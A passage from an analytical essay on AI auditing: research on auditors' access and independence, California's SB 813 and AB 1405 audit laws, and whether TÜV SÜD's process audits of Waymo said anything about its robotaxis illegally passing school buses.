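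*Auditing Work* (2024), by Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues, draws on interviews with 16 people involved in New York's audits of hiring tools. The main problem was access to data, which auditors found very hard to get from employers and vendors even though the law required the audits. The interviewees also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and the law didn't settle what made one independent. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2025), Victor Ojewale, Ryan Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and catalogued 435 audit tools. Many of the tools help auditors evaluate a system, but far fewer help them discover harms or get anyone to act on a finding.

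The findings on access, disclosure and standards are fairly convincing because they are consistent across studies with different samples. The studies are less informative about payment, since interviews are a poor way to measure an influence that auditors may not recognise or admit. The results that New York employers paid for and then withheld are better evidence that the client has too much control, at least over publication. The research also mostly leaves out the people who could say most about failed audits, such as companies that refused access or people harmed by a system that had passed.

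None of the studies could randomly sample AI auditors because no complete list of them existed, though California is about to start one.

### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both and that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create rules specific to California while national and international standards were still developing.

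California's SB 813 creates "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for recognition by 1 January 2028. An organisation can accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. The scheme is voluntary, and the law explicitly doesn't require anyone to hire such an organisation in order to develop or use AI in California.

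AB 1405 goes further. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without being on a public register. The enacted version in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains these independence rules:

- Auditors can't have a financial, business or other relationship with the company that would be likely to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as one.
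- They can't audit a system or procedure that they materially helped to design, build or run.
- Individuals can't seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on its audit.
- Individuals who had significant responsibility for the subject of the audit as employees of the company must wait 12 months before auditing it.

An earlier version also banned auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The legislature dropped the ban, so an auditor can now discuss a job with a company right after giving it a favourable report. Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their profession's standards.

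The rules rightly require the auditor's report to describe the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that was not assessed and any important gaps in evidence or access. But the report goes to the audited company, and neither law requires anyone to publish it. Independent verification organisations must report to the state each year on their methods, funding and governance, but they don't have to report what they found.

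### What California left open

Both laws define a covered AI audit as an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs in order to comply with state law, which makes it a form of organisational assurance. Under an earlier draft of SB 813, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a covered audit would have verified whether the AI system or model itself complied with the law. A new state commission would have written minimum standards for safety and reliability, and more demanding standards for companies that wanted to exceed the minimum.

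Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the state-written standards. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) welcomed this but still called the framework premature. Its objection has some merit, because auditors can't check a product against standards that don't exist, and writing them can be slow, as Europe's delays show. But waiting also has a drawback, since companies are already buying audits with no agreed standard and no register.

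The narrow definition probably benefits researchers who send test questions to a health chatbot. They aren't examining the company's internal controls, so they shouldn't need to register. A broader definition could have made it illegal to run the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health without registering.

It is also unclear how many audits the register will affect. When the committee wrote its analysis in July 2026, California had no law requiring independent audits of AI. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that she expects the laws to be a first step towards "more required or expected audits". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has proposed compulsory outside evaluation for the most advanced AI. According to the committee, Anthropic's plan would give evaluators access to the company's most capable models and its unredacted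 risk report. The evaluators would publish their own review, with few limits beyond protecting confidential information. California's laws do not guarantee auditors access or the right to publish.

Some auditors want the register. BABL AI, whose founder testified for an earlier version of the bill, said the register would strengthen trust by setting clear criteria for independence and conduct. It may well do so, but registered firms will also benefit from a ban on unregistered competitors. The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The enacted law allows registration fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme, which could be a heavy burden on firms if only a few dozen register.

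Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive, so courts will have to decide how much weight to give it. A company could therefore show a jury a favourable opinion on its procedures, even though the case is about what its product did. The agency still has to decide which methods it will accept from independent verification organisations, and whether those organisations will have to test the model.

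## A robotaxi operator with audited safety processes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has already paid for audits of its procedures, and California plans to regulate audits of this kind. Waymo's cars drive on public streets, where police, bus cameras and bystanders can record what they do, so outsiders can compare the audits with the cars' behaviour over the same months.

### What TÜV SÜD reviewed

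The auditor was TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. It is separate from TÜV Rheinland, which certified the breast implant maker. TÜV SÜD reviewed three Waymo programmes, all with favourable results.

| Programme | Announced | Criteria | What the reviewers did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dealings with police, fire and ambulance crews | December 2024 | AVSC guidelines on first responders | Assessed the programme and took part in driving tests on a closed course |
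| Safety case | November 2025 | AVSC best practice and ISO 15026-2 | Read policies and interviewed staff |
| Remote assistance | November 2025 | AVSC best practice | Reviewed training and practice, and visited a site for several days |

AVSC is an industry consortium that writes best practices for automated vehicles. Waymo's head of safety best practices said the company had spent years "informing" such practices, so Waymo had some influence on the kind of criteria it was judged by.

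Waymo says that TÜV SÜD took part in closed-course driving tests during the 2024 review, which checked whether the cars could recognise officers' instructions and handle an accident scene. For the 2025 audits, Waymo describes checks of documents and working practices but no driving tests. The audit of the safety case programme covered how Waymo writes its safety claims, finds evidence for them and keeps the case up to date. Waymo's two announcements do not mention school buses, the number of interviews, any shortcomings or how often remote agents give wrong answers.

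### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

When an American school bus picks up or drops off children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Drivers generally have to stop and wait because children may be crossing the road.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued down its other side past the stop arm (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). NHTSA, the road safety regulator, learned of the incident from the media and opened an inquiry on 17 October.

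The Atlanta incident led the Austin Independent School District in Texas to review video from its bus cameras. A district police official told FOX 7 Austin that the bus drivers had reported nothing (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). By 20 November the district had found 19 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, including one while a student was still in the road.

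Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to an interaction between two parts of the software. One was meant to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The other predicted what other road users would do, and a release dated 20 August changed how it did so. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and the car drove on, passing the bus illegally.

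| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August software widely |
| 22 September | Atlanta incident |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its inquiry |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee orders an urgent update |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the update across the fleet |
| 20 November | Austin reports 19 passes and asks Waymo to stop driving in bus hours |
| 1 December | Another pass in Austin |
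| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles for the update it has already installed |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Further incidents in Austin |

The school district's letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), says that five of the 19 passes came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of these may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but that can't explain the pass on 1 December. The bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for almost a minute, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*.

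School Transportation News reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that Austin's total had reached 24 by mid-January. That is five more in about five weeks of term, compared with the seven or eight expected at the earlier rate. The new cases show that the update didn't solve the problem, but they can't show whether it helped, because the chance of five or fewer would have been about one in four even if it had done nothing.

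### The question to the remote agent

The incident on 12 January involved remote assistance, one of the programmes TÜV SÜD had audited. When a Waymo car is unsure about its surroundings, it can send a question to a human agent. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs what happened, partly from video. (The NTSB, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and makes recommendations that are not binding.)

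At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus was picking up students on a road with two through lanes in each direction, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the car behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

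This does not look like the failure described in the recall, because the car stopped correctly and asked for help. Even a complete fix for the August fault might not have prevented it. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes too far in its headline, since the NTSB has not determined a cause. The agent's answer was wrong, but investigators still have to establish why, and why the car acted on it. In announcing the audit, Waymo had said that its cars don't rely solely on agents' answers and always put the safest course first, which on 12 January was to stay stopped.

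### Investigations up to December 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first inquiry with a "recall query" covering 2,895 vehicles. The query will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

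Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the software update, but the monthly rate may still have fallen. The August software was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, and NHTSA opened its query almost a year after that. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the following year, the monthly rate would have fallen by 75%. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA has kept the real totals confidential. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car is cited only if someone catches the violation.

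Both agencies are also investigating a collision near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. A nine-year-old girl ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, and a Waymo hit her, causing minor injuries. The company told Reuters that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). NHTSA is asking whether the car should have been more cautious so close to a school at drop-off time, which can't be determined from how well it braked.

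In November 2026 Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns cars that entered closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide while it worked on a remedy.

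The other recall concerns the cars' ability to follow an officer directing traffic by hand, which TÜV SÜD had confirmed on the closed course in 2024. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The recall is consistent with the 2024 result, because a car can recognise a hand signal on a test course and still do the wrong thing when a lorry passes in front of the officer. The software was also updated during the two years between the test and the recall.

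As of early December 2026, the NTSB had not published a probable cause for the school bus incidents, and NHTSA's query was still open.

### Whether the audits failed

TÜV SÜD's opinion on the safety case programme, like the watchmaker's certificate, was about a method, so it would be unfair to conclude from the school bus incidents that the opinion was wrong. The recall report also contains some evidence that Waymo's procedures worked. Waymo's monitoring picked up an early case on 22 September, its engineers found the cause in October, and a committee ordered an update outside the normal schedule.

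Waymo was analysing a rise in illegal passes during October, before the district's letter, which also qualifies the popular account that outsiders found what Waymo had missed. But the public learned of the problem from a video in Atlanta and a school district's cameras, and outside pressure may have influenced the recall. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it planned a recall. On 2 December, Waymo's safety board decided to conduct one.

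Other parts of the record are evidence against the method itself. Waymo shipped the August release with the fault in it. It then reported "successful validation" of the update, but its cars kept passing school buses. One missed fault may be bad luck, but after a second failure on the same hazard, a reviewer should ask how Waymo tests for it. By March the company was working with the district on tests with real school buses to study their lights and stop arms, which would have been more useful before its cars began driving near school buses.

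Waymo also refused the district's request to stop driving during school bus hours until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating when it knows its cars are breaking a traffic law. He is right to treat this as a question about process. An auditor could check whether Waymo had written criteria for suspending service and followed them in this case.

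The remote assistance audit is harder to dismiss as irrelevant, because it covered the programme in which an agent gave a wrong answer. But one wrong answer doesn't prove that the training was poor or that the audit missed anything. Judging either requires the agents' error rate, which is missing. If agents answered one question in 100 wrongly, a visitor who watched 50 answers would have a 60% chance of seeing no mistakes, and might not see a single question about a school bus. A better audit would send agents recorded scenes with known answers, including school buses with their lights on and off, and publish the share they get wrong. NHTSA moved in this direction in December 2025, when it asked Waymo for its criteria for letting a car proceed past a stopped bus and for video of any remote assistance (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

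The audits therefore probably did what TÜV SÜD was hired to do. But a parent in Austin who read in November 2025 that an independent auditor had confirmed the safety case programme would not have learned whether the cars stopped for school buses.

### Are the cars worse than people at this?

Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. They committed the vast majority of the thousands of violations that Austin's cameras recorded in the same school year, and they drove five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January. Waymo believed that its November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman roughly estimates that the cars' record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

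Whether either claim is right depends on how often Waymo cars encounter stopped buses compared with human drivers. Suppose human drivers committed 5,000 violations while Waymo cars committed 24. If Waymo cars had one encounter for every 1,000 human ones, they would have committed about five violations at the human rate, so 24 is almost five times the expected number. If they had one for every 100, the expected number would be 50, and Waymo's violation rate would be about half the human rate. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many times each car has encountered a stopped bus, but neither claim has much support until someone publishes that number.

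Koopman also points out that a person with dozens of these violations would probably have lost their licence. The comparison is a little harsh, since Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, roughly what 150 average American drivers cover in a year. But a fault in Waymo's software affects every car until the company fixes it, while 150 human drivers wouldn't all make the same mistake for the same reason.

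### Crash rates and a rare hazard

Waymo's strongest evidence is its crash record. The company says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In a 2025 comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles, its researchers found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. They divided the crashes Waymo reported to the government by the miles its cars drove, then compared that rate with human rates from police records and mileage estimates for the same cities. They adjusted for where in each city the cars drove and for human drivers' injury crashes that are never reported to the police.

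Waymo employees make those adjustments, which involve judgement. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars without emergency braking, so a sober person in a new car would be a tougher comparison. The average is still the right benchmark for asking whether robotaxis make the streets safer, and the reported gap is too large for these factors to explain easily.

Koopman objects that if the school bus fault was new in autumn 2025, the cars had driven their earlier safe miles on different software, so those miles did not predict how the new version would behave around buses. A long record covering many releases is good evidence that Waymo's updates are usually safe, but it reveals little about a recently introduced fault.

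The school bus incidents also caused no collisions, so they don't appear in the crash rates. Even a few collisions would barely have changed the overall rate. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, one of them at a stopped school bus. A robotaxi fleet that had ten crashes at school buses and 190 elsewhere over the same distance would still have 80% fewer crashes overall, even though it was ten times as dangerous to children getting on and off the bus.

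A reader replied to Koopman that many fewer deaths and injuries overall might justify rare cases in which the cars do worse. If the crash figures are right, stopping the service for about eight hours a day would have left some passengers travelling with more dangerous human drivers. But as Koopman suggests, Waymo could instead have put safety drivers in the cars or used the buses' online tracking to avoid the buses.
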